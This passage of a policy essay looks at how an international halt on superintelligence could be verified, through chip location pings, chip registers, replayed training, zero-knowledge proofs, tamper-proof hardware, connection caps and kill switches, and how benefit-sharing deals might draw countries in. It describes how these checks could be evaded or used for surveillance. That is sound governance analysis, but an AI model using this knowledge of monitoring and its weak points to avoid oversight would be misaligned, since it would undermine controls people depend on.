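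But a local moratorium would not affect the run in the example, because the chips are abroad, and it might encourage the move. It also leaves existing data centers in operation, including the American ones that already train advanced AI. A nationwide moratorium could still slow the largest developers for a while, since each generation of models has tended to need bigger sites and other countries would take time to build them.

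A town that turns a company away to protect its water supply or electricity bills gets what it wanted even if the company builds elsewhere. But people near the new site may be worse off, especially if their government allows fewer protests, so local victories can conflict with many AI-ethics critics' concern for poorer countries.

All three defenses also have to hold up under competition between companies and countries. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The problem is real even though their employers would benefit from limits that also bound foreign rivals. A ban that sent the most valuable AI work abroad would soon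 face pressure for repeal. Rules on disclosure or discrimination are easier to keep in place, because foreign companies must also follow them to sell in the same market.

### Which critics face the charge

The rules the Stanford group wants do not need security enforcement. Its members want neither a ban nor a moratorium, and they want each sector's regulator to govern how people use AI. An American hospital has to obey American health rules whether its AI software was trained in Texas or in Malaysia. The group may be wrong that AI will behave like a normal technology, in which case its rules would be too weak, but its position would still be consistent.

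The *Stochastic Parrots* authors are in much the same position. A government can make disclosure a condition of selling a product and hold the seller responsible for harm. A foreign developer could lie about its training data, so the regulator would need auditors and a right to demand records. The authors' reply does not rule that out.

AlgorithmWatch's position is consistent, because governments can carry out rights assessments under ordinary law, but it is incomplete. Müller and Spielkamp also want guardrails against long-term risks. If those include avoiding superintelligence, AlgorithmWatch will have to explain what should happen when another country builds it. They have good reason to be careful about the answer, because they argue that human rights violations can erode democracy and make it harder for countries to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. An abusive inspection regime could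 cause the same damage, although this argument doesn't help to find a hidden training run.

The charge applies to AI Now in part. Its proposed bans on harmful uses and limits on data centers can work within one country. Its larger aim is to turn away from large-scale AI, and American law could achieve that only for companies within its reach. That may be enough for an institute mainly concerned with the power of American companies over the American public. If AI Now wants to end large-scale AI everywhere, it needs a policy for foreign developers. It has not ruled out a treaty or inspections, so its position is incomplete but not contradictory.

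Gebru and Torres have the most ambitious goal. Their call to abandon AGI needs no inspectors if it is only an appeal to researchers, but then it won't stop anyone who disagrees. Lawmakers who turned it into a ban would face the same difficulties as MIRI in deciding which systems count as general and finding the people still building them, including those abroad. Gebru and Torres do not propose such a law, and Gebru's 2026 interview is about building alternatives. The objection to their position is therefore that it may not work, not that it is inconsistent.

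The full charge of inconsistency would apply to someone who demanded a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence and refused any inspection across borders. None of these critics has taken that position. They could consistently support a prohibition if they accepted a civilian inspectorate with published rules, independent appeals and authority over only the largest training runs. They would then have to defend some of the intrusion that a halt requires, and explain what the inspectorate should do if a government refused it entry.

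## Whether AI chips can be checked without watching their users

Any inspectorate, civilian or not, that polices large training runs needs to know where AI chips are and what they are computing. Engineers can already estimate a chip's location without learning anything about the people who use it. Checking what a chip computes is much harder. The methods that would best protect users are unfinished, and some of the others require someone to handle sensitive records.

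### Timing a signal to find a chip

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips. GPS signals often can't get through data center walls, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that they are not secure enough against tampering. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* set out this method, which engineers call delay-based or ping-based location verification.

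The system's operator places trusted servers, called landmarks, at known sites around the world. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that identifies it. A landmark sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, which the chip signs with its private key. The signature shows that the right chip answered, and the response time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper from GeoComply, a company in the location business, describes combining this identity check with servers at known sites.

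That limit comes from the speed of light, which in optical fiber is about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge went out, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers from the landmark. Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore, and the chip answers a Singapore landmark in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 400 kilometers of the landmark. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

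Real signals take longer than the minimum because cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so the true distance is usually well below the calculated limit. Landmarks in several cities can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the calculated limit of each one.

Even so, the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than four times the area of Singapore, so the method can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart.

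Supporters of chip tracking are right that a data center chip's location doesn't reveal where its users are. A phone's location tracks one person, but one of these chips may serve thousands of people in an hour. The chip's reply to a location check contains a signature but no information about the chip's work.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of the U.S. Congress proposed location verification to stop chip smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members from both parties, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced a matching bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in July the White House called on the government to explore the idea. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion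 to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Every advanced chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had diverted it to a forbidden country. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms count. Options include ping-based verification and periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. The Center for AI Safety also mentions certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips. Audits and certification would suit secure facilities with no connection to outside networks.

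The revised bill would give Commerce a year to require the basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could take another two to require them. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman, who supports a pause on AI development, thinks this is far too late and also wants inspections at random times, as in nuclear arms control.

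Supporters are trying to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. The Chinese government objected in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add three chip measures aimed at China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called the move a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

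On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Congress had not yet settled the bill's final text.

The Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the United States, while an agreement to stop superintelligence would also have to cover chips in American data centers and chips that Huawei makes in China. The Act could show whether the technology works on a large scale, but it leaves one government in charge, so it could not show whether rival governments would both trust the technology.

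### The Clipper chip comparison

Critics of the bill compare it to the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. The chip had a built-in way for the government to decrypt them. A year later, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that mechanism. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip, and political support for it collapsed.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued in 2025 that the Chip Security Act would deliberately add a weak point to valuable technology. American and allied governments, hospitals and utilities use the same chips that exporters sell abroad. An attacker who found a fault in the chips' location software might learn where sensitive systems are, or even disable them.

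The Center for AI Safety replies that Clipper was built to read people's communications, whereas location software would have no access to a chip's data or calculations. Clipper also needed special hardware and secret algorithms. Ping-based verification could work through a software update, using the same signing feature customers already use to confirm that a chip is genuine. Chips already send their operators temperature and power readings, which reveal more about a company's activities than a location accurate to within 50 miles would.

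This convincingly answers the surveillance charge. It answers the security charge less well, because software that can't read anything may still contain a fault. The history of Clipper is only partly helpful here too. The AT&T researcher Matt Blaze published a flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. This showed that a required mechanism can fail at its own job, but it didn't show that the mechanism exposes everyone to attack.

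The argument over kill switches is more evenly balanced. The 2025 Senate version required the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy took this as a step toward remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety says the Act explicitly forbids such features, but the text it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Officials therefore couldn't use this law to demand a kill switch, but a manufacturer could add one voluntarily, or Congress could require one in another law.

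Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan would have stopped chips from starting up without a proper license. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a license to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Critics can't hold the present bill responsible for a future one, but they have reason to connect the two.

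### Nvidia's shift and China's suspicions

Nvidia's public position has changed greatly. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. The company campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

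Foster says Nvidia's staff told him something different in private. He says their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." MIT Technology Review published his account in November 2026, and Newsroom America summarized it. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in the story, but other evidence also suggests that verification is possible. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop", and researchers have demonstrated it on H100 chips.

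On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025. Customers use the tool, which covers more than 100,000 chips so far, to show the identity and location of their chips when BIS, the American export-control agency, audits them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the change as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

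Under Fleet Intelligence, the customer holds the location records and produces them for an audit, which gives the government less information than a permanent feed would. But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the rule takes effect, what happens to companies that refuse, or whether BIS will receive data outside audits. The signed reports behind the tool also work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, so the very large number of H100s already in use would need another check.

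The Chinese government distrusts the idea of checking AI chips. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. Transformer reports that people in the industry fear compulsory tracking would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

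This is a bigger problem for a halt than for export controls. The U.S. government doesn't need China's consent to track American exports, but under a treaty, Chinese officials would have to accept checks on their own data centers. They are worried about what else the software on an American chip might do, so telling them that a ping reveals only a location would not be enough. They would probably want to read the code and run some of the landmarks themselves. American officials would want the same for Chinese chips.

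### Costs, limits and the chip register

*Tracking AI Chips*, published by CSET in September 2026, is the most detailed assessment of location verification. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare the available methods on accuracy, security, and how easily a regulator could verify and repeat them. They prefer a centralized ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They find it more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail chips in. They think it would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they warn that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

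The most important shortcoming is that a ping can't show who is using a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a server in Singapore, which might belong to Google's regional cloud or to a shell company training a model for a Chinese developer. The remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on that difference. To enforce it, officials need to know who a data center's customers are. Identity checks can help them find out, but they are much more intrusive than location verification.

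Cost estimates vary, but all are small for this industry. IAPS thinks a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The H100 demonstration used rented cloud servers, so a regulator might not have to buy that many. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Even $12.5 million would be about 0.2% of the value of the chips that smugglers reportedly took to China in 2024.

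Tracking AI chips would take time as well as money. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that law-abiding companies would spend time on unproven systems and false alarms while smuggling networks carried on. CSET's finding that the system would generate leads partly answers this objection, because investigators could concentrate on suspicious cases, though someone would still have to deal with all the false alarms.

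The ping reveals little, but a regulator needs a list of where each chip should be to interpret it. CSET recommends that one body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) track every chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands. To avoid conflicts of interest, it wants a third party certified by BIS to operate the servers. Under the March 2026 bill, the Commerce Department could also maintain its own record of where each advanced chip sent abroad is and who uses it. Rehman would make that record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a treaty later.

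A register like this would show how many chips each company has and where it is expanding, which competitors would like to know. It would reveal more about a few small buyers. If a newspaper abroad bought its own advanced chips so that no cloud company could see its reporters' questions, it would appear on an American government list. The list wouldn't contain the questions, but a government that disliked the newspaper could still find it useful to know that the newspaper had the chips.

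According to the Center for AI Safety, companies would hold the location data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the March text calls for a report whenever a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. A long network failure could therefore bring an innocent company to the attention of BIS. Congress could reduce this risk by having the register identify chips by number and leaving owners' names with the seller until an investigator had grounds to ask for them.

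### Repeating parts of a training run

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check this by rerunning samples of the chip's computations.

Suppose a developer trains a model in 1,000 steps and saves a copy of the weights after every 100. It computes a hash, a short string of characters, for each copy and for the data and code used in each group of steps. It gives the hashes to the inspectors and then cannot rewrite its records without being caught.

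The inspectors then pick steps 401 to 500 at random. The developer takes the weights from step 400, along with the code and data for the next 100 steps, to a secure facility. A computer there confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the 100 steps, and compares the result with the weights the developer saved at step 500. The inspectors learn whether the two match without needing to see the weights or the data.

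Inspectors can check a large run without repeating much of it. If a developer divided its record into 1,000 parts and 50 of them were false, a random sample of 60 parts would include at least one false part more than 95% of the time. Repeating those 60 parts would take 6% of the computation used in the original run. Chips round their results and don't always add numbers in the same order, so two correct runs of the same part can differ slightly. The developer would have to record the order of operations, or inspectors would have to allow for small differences.

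Both governments would also have to trust the secure facility. A developer would be handing over its most valuable files and would want to be certain they could not leak. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Confirming the declared work is not enough, because the same chips might also have done something else. Scher and Thiergart address this with compute accounting. The data center records how it used every chip, inspectors verify the records, and the operator shows that the remaining time was too short for a forbidden run.

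This is demanding if the limits are as low as MIRI's. In a month, 1,000 H100s working at 40% of full speed can perform about 10²⁴ operations, which is MIRI's upper limit. A run of 10²² operations, the threshold for needing approval, would take less than 1% of that month. To show that it had not done such a run, the operator would have to account for more than 99% of its chips' time.

Most data centers spend part of that time answering users' requests. Inspectors could repeat samples of this work too, but the secure facility would need the requests, which include people's questions about their health, their businesses and their politics. As with network taps, keeping requests for a check would conflict with zero data retention. Repeating training intrudes much less on users' privacy, although the training data may contain personal information, especially if the developer trained the model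 on past conversations.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a secure facility. It is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and others can check it without seeing the private inputs. In the example above, the developer could prove that the approved code had turned the weights from step 400 into those from step 500, and nobody else would have to hold either file. An operator could also prove that a model had answered a set of requests, without disclosing the requests.

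These proofs are still far too slow for routine use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the computation they require as enormous, despite rapid progress. For example, zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, a pass that a modern chip completes in well under a second. Proving months of frontier training this way is infeasible. The proofs also don't hide the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), according to the same paper. Companies would therefore lose some trade secrets, though their users would not be exposed.

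Trusted hardware is more practical. Nvidia already sells chips with the kind of sealed area MIRI has suggested, a feature called confidential computing. Two governments could agree on a short program that reads the operator's records inside this area and reports only whether the operator is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes confidential computing as a promising tool for checking compliance with treaties. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-funded government, which a treaty has to plan for.

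Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would give stronger protection. Engineers would place a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the operator declared. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such devices could confirm how much computing power and data a training run used, how many weights the model has, and some facts about further training. Companies often keep these figures secret, but they contain nothing about individual users.

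In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but wrote that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. A year later, MIRI's agreement still treated tamper-resistant chip mechanisms as something for the future. Rodriguez and Cox estimated that Plan A's verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first, which is hundreds of times more than any estimate for location verification.

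The Clipper comparison fits a FlexHEG better than it fits a ping. A FlexHEG's processor can read a chip's memory, so it could report on the chip's users if someone changed its program. It could also restrict which other chips the chip may communicate with. Protection therefore depends on who can approve an update. If each government had to consent to every change and outsiders could read the code, neither could secretly use the device against the other's citizens. If each government controlled the devices in its own country, the arrangement would give the foreign inspector some assurance but the local population very little.

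### Telling inference from training

Inspectors could avoid most of these problems if they could recognize training from the outside. Training and inference use electricity in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings would be reliable if a government were determined to mislead inspectors. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips.

Large training runs need fast connections because groups of chips must keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, one full exchange is about 200 gigabytes. Sending text to users takes far less bandwidth. A group of chips that produced 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would send out less than half a megabyte a second. If inspectors capped the group's outside connection at one megabyte a second, it could still serve its users comfortably, but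 each full exchange would take more than two days, and training normally requires many thousands of them.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the hardware, but would not need to see any code, weights or conversations. Engineers could probably build such groups with small changes to existing technology. The limit on outside connection speed would have to be looser for video, which needs far more data than text, and better methods for training over slow connections would make the limit less effective.

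How well the cap works depends on the size of training run an agreement forbids. At 40% of full speed, 128 H100s would need about 62 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the cap would be a good safeguard against training at that scale. But they could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in less than eight months, so an agreement with a limit that low would also need more frequent visits or some of the other checks.

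Training and inference are also harder to tell apart than they used to be. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones, so inference makes up much of the computing. An AI system that does AI research works by answering requests, so from the outside its work may look the same as a busy chatbot's.

Even a check that records no content can reveal something about it. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, in which the size and timing of encrypted data packets often revealed the topic of a conversation with a chatbot. Inspectors with access to a data center's cables could in principle learn topics the same way. Recording only the total traffic for each hour would avoid most of this risk and still show whether an operator had stayed under a cap.

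### What each check reveals

How much privacy users keep therefore depends largely on what an agreement forbids. If it bans only very large training runs, inspectors can rely on chip locations, site visits and connection limits, none of which requires reading anyone's conversations. But to enforce rules about how people use AI, such as a ban on using models for dangerous biological research, a person or a program has to examine what users ask. Plan A includes rules of this kind, so better chip technology alone would not remove the case for its caps on private inference. Inspectors could enforce MIRI's compute limits with much less access to users' data.

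Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspections can also make up for much of the missing technology. Inspections favor privacy as long as the inspectors count machines without examining the data on them. But governments would have to let foreign officials into their most valuable data centers, and they may find that harder to accept than the loss of their citizens' privacy.

| Method | What it reveals about chips | What it reveals about companies | What it reveals about users |
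|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location check | Identity and approximate location | Roughly where their chips are | Nothing |
| Central chip register | Intended location and owner | Size and growth of their stock | Names of small buyers who own advanced chips |
| Physical inspection | Number, type and exact site | Layout and equipment | Nothing, if inspectors don't open any data |
| Repeating samples of training | Whether the declared work is genuine | Weights, code and data, inside the secure facility | Personal information in the training data, inside the facility |
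| Repeating samples of inference | Whether the declared work is genuine | Weights and code, inside the secure facility | The sampled conversations, inside the facility |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the declared work is genuine | Model architecture, with the methods of early 2025 | Nothing |
| Trusted hardware | Whatever the approved program reports | Usually computing power used and model size | Nothing, unless someone breaks the hardware or changes the program |
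| Connection limit | Whether they could join a large training run | Network layout and amount of traffic | Nothing from hourly totals; possibly topics from individual packets |

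## Whether sharing the benefits would answer exclusion

Even discreet chip checks would require countries to admit foreign inspectors and accept limits on a technology that others developed first. Several proposals offer them a share of AI's benefits in return. The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes such a treaty among four possible ways to govern AI and discusses how governments could encourage others to take part.

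### The nuclear bargain and its record

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. The article doesn't specify amounts or oblige any supplier to sell a particular reactor. Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline for disarmament.

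India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats argued that the treaty would stop new countries from acquiring weapons while the existing nuclear powers could build more. The division was also permanent, because only countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 could count as nuclear-weapon states. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in a 1998 essay. India had its own reason to object, since it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, but it described the treaty's terms accurately.

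Technical cooperation has produced real but modest benefits. The IAEA has helped poorer countries set up radiotherapy for cancer patients. It also helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads disease in cattle, from its main island by releasing males sterilized with radiation. Nuclear electricity has spread much less. Africa's only operating nuclear power station is in South Africa, where French companies built it before the country joined the NPT. Governments pay into the IAEA's technical cooperation fund voluntarily. The agency also helps India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India civilian technology as well, which is one of the main rewards the treaty offers countries for joining.

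The disarmament promise has a mixed record too. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but all five recognized nuclear powers still have them. The NPT was due to run for 25 years, which gave the other members a chance to make its renewal depend on disarmament. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for new promises, including a complete ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty the next year, but it has never taken effect.

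Similar promises in other fields have often fallen short. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that poorer countries usually share their genetic resources without receiving the pandemic products that northern researchers develop from them. They add that these countries still lag in space technology, despite the UN's call for space exploration to benefit everyone.

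Supporters of a halt can still take some encouragement from the NPT, which has 191 parties despite its modest rewards. Many governments probably joined because they did not want their neighbors to have nuclear weapons. Countries might accept a halt for a similar reason if they believed superintelligence threatened them.

### What MIRI's agreement promises members

Scher and colleagues quote the NPT's preamble, which says the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology should be available to all members, and write that their own preamble tries to follow it. But their agreement has no equivalent of the duty to help in the NPT's Article IV. The main benefit members get is permission to own and use large numbers of AI chips under inspection.

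Even this permission has limits. The Executive Council of the United States and China could cap the world's annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. The cap would allow only for replacements and modest growth, so a country starting with few chips might have trouble catching up. Members would also need the owners' consent to use models that others had trained.

A country without large clusters would gain little from joining. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, unless the coalition forbade it. Scher and colleagues outline how governments might reach the agreement, and they mention pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without running their own programs. But they call the outline hypothetical and give no amounts.

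The council could also take the benefit away. Possible verification methods include devices that let it disable chips remotely if it cannot confirm compliance. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, destroy its large clusters or move them to a place abroad that the council approved, even if it had paid for them itself. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a country from collecting chips as a member and then leaving to build superintelligence. Their fear is reasonable, since North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons, but these rules would mean that members never fully control their own hardware.

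Ordinary members would have very little say in decisions. They could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. The council could invite some members to its debates, and every member would have a representative in the division that interprets the research restrictions, but either great power could veto changes to those restrictions. The council's members would pay the regular budget, which would spare poorer countries the cost but leave the two great powers in control of the money.

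MIRI's agreement is still fairer than the NPT in one important way, because its ban would also bind the United States and China, while the NPT let five countries keep the weapons it denied to everyone else.

### Compute shares under Plan A

Plan A is more generous. According to Alexander in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, middle powers (countries with substantial resources but much less influence than the United States or China) would receive a share of compute for joining. A middle power with enough chips could use the published algorithms to train a model close to the agreed ceiling, which MIRI's agreement would not allow.

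Alexander doesn't say how large the shares would be or what the poorest countries would receive. Even if the AI Futures Project is right that three to six countries would have strong AI companies by 2035, more than 180 would have none. Many of those countries would benefit from a wider choice of foreign suppliers, but they would still be buying AI from abroad.

The chips would eventually have software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time. If the middle powers' chips had it too, a country that offended one of the two governments could lose its compute even if the other objected. The software would be meant to enforce the deal, but either government could also use it in a trade dispute.

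A compute share might give a country more bargaining power over time, and so more influence under Plan A, though the gain would be smaller if another government could switch off the chips. 1a3orn doubts that either great power would let other countries cast the deciding vote, and expects China in particular to object to a body in which democracies could outvote it.

### Sharing models, computing power or money

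*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides benefit sharing into sharing the resources for AI development, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

Access to finished systems is the easiest benefit to provide. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or acquire AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves poorly. Governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting stricter rules. But Dennis and colleagues note that by January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A new promise of access would therefore add something only if it lowered prices, improved service in local languages or protected countries from being cut off. Access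 would also do little for the many people in poorer countries who are offline.

Governments could share computing power by subsidizing it or by pooling it, as European countries pool resources for particle physics at CERN. Dennis and colleagues think cloud computing would be more flexible than donated chips because the provider could increase, reduce or withdraw it as needs changed, but that flexibility is a drawback for a country worried about dependence.

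Know-how is much harder to take back, because people keep their skills even if a foreign government cancels the program that trained them. But they may leave the country. Only about one-fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022. MIRI's agreement would also forbid members to teach or publish prohibited research, so training would have to concentrate on approved uses such as medicine.

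The GovAI report also considers cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund. Current spending is small by the industry's standards. The U.S. government's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million, a little more than the estimated $78 million of computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4. *Position* (2026) instead proposes taxing AI use, so that countries with little compute would also receive revenue. If the customer's country collected the tax, the revenue would not depend on a foreign donor's yearly decision. The supplier could still leave that country, but it would lose its customers there.

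| Offer | What a country receives | Who could withdraw it | Does it bring a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Permission to own large clusters under inspection | The Executive Council | Not on the council |
| Plan A | A share of compute, plus published algorithms | The United States or China, by halting the chips | A say weighted by bargaining power |
| Model access | Use of finished systems | The supplier or its government | Only if members help run the supplier |
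| Cloud compute | Use of chips abroad | The provider or its government | No |
| Know-how | Training and research skills | Nobody, once people have learned them | No |
| Money | Grants, company shares or tax revenue | Usually the payer, for future payments | No, although company shares may carry votes in the company |

### A country with 1% of the permitted compute

Suppose an agreement permits 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide and gives 1% of them, or 100,000 chips, to a country of 50 million people. If each chip produced 780 tokens a second, together they would produce about 135,000 tokens a day for every citizen, far more than most people would use in conversation. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.75 billion a year, or $35 per citizen, which is a fair amount to offer in cash instead.

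If the chips were abroad, the country could start using them quickly, without building a data center or a power plant. But in a dispute, the host government could order the operator to cut off the country's access, and any hospital or tax office that relied on the chips would lose its AI the same day.

Housing the chips at home would take about 70 megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling and other equipment. Local engineers would gain experience, and a foreign government could not simply order the operator to cut the country off. That government could still refuse to supply replacements, which the country would need within a few years. The country would also need a model to run, because MIRI's agreement does not promise access to other countries' models. An open-weight model it had already downloaded would be the safest choice. If the council could disable the chips remotely, though,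 having them at home would give the country much less independence.

The cash would be more useful to a country with poor electricity or urgent needs. It could spend $1.75 billion on clinics, power lines or AI rented from several suppliers. The payer could stop future payments but couldn't take back a clinic. But money wouldn't guarantee access to compute, because rental prices could double or suppliers could refuse to sell.

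A fund would be more secure than annual payments. At a 4% return, it would need about $44 billion to pay the same amount each year. The country would also need to control where the money was held. In 2021 the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept in New York.

In all three cases, the country could receive everything it was promised and still have no say in whether the 1% rises to 2% or when the halt ends.

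### Dependence on foreign suppliers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying on access alone. It warns that the United States or China could copy sensitive data from countries that use American or Chinese AI, withhold the best systems or demand worse terms of trade. A country that avoided foreign AI for this reason could fall behind economically and militarily. Critics of digital colonialism have a similar worry about rented computing power.

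Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to pool their chips and researchers and build frontier models together. They advise these countries to minimize their use of compute that is foreign-owned or located outside the partnership. Plan A could allow such a project up to the plan's ceiling. MIRI's agreement would forbid it, which would rule out the main way Abecassis and colleagues recommend escaping dependence.

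But a halt would also make dependence less dangerous. If nobody could build better models, a downloaded open-weight model would stay useful for much longer, and the country would lose less by refusing foreign services. It would still need replacement chips, so a guaranteed supply of them might be more valuable to it than access to the newest model.

Dennis and colleagues warn that relying on promised benefits could leave countries more vulnerable if a frontier power later withdrew them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, advises middle powers to get written guarantees of access, specify when a supplier may suspend it, and keep enough local expertise to monitor foreign systems. These precautions would help in an ordinary dispute, but a powerful government could still break its promises.

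Forethought, a research group, discusses a more forceful guarantee, a "chips for frontier access" deal in which middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to its best AI. If the United States withdrew that access, the middle powers could use kill switches to destroy American data centers. The kill switches would make the threat mutual, but they could turn a commercial dispute into a military crisis. The deal would suit countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment far better than countries with nothing comparable to withhold.

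### How sharing could weaken a halt

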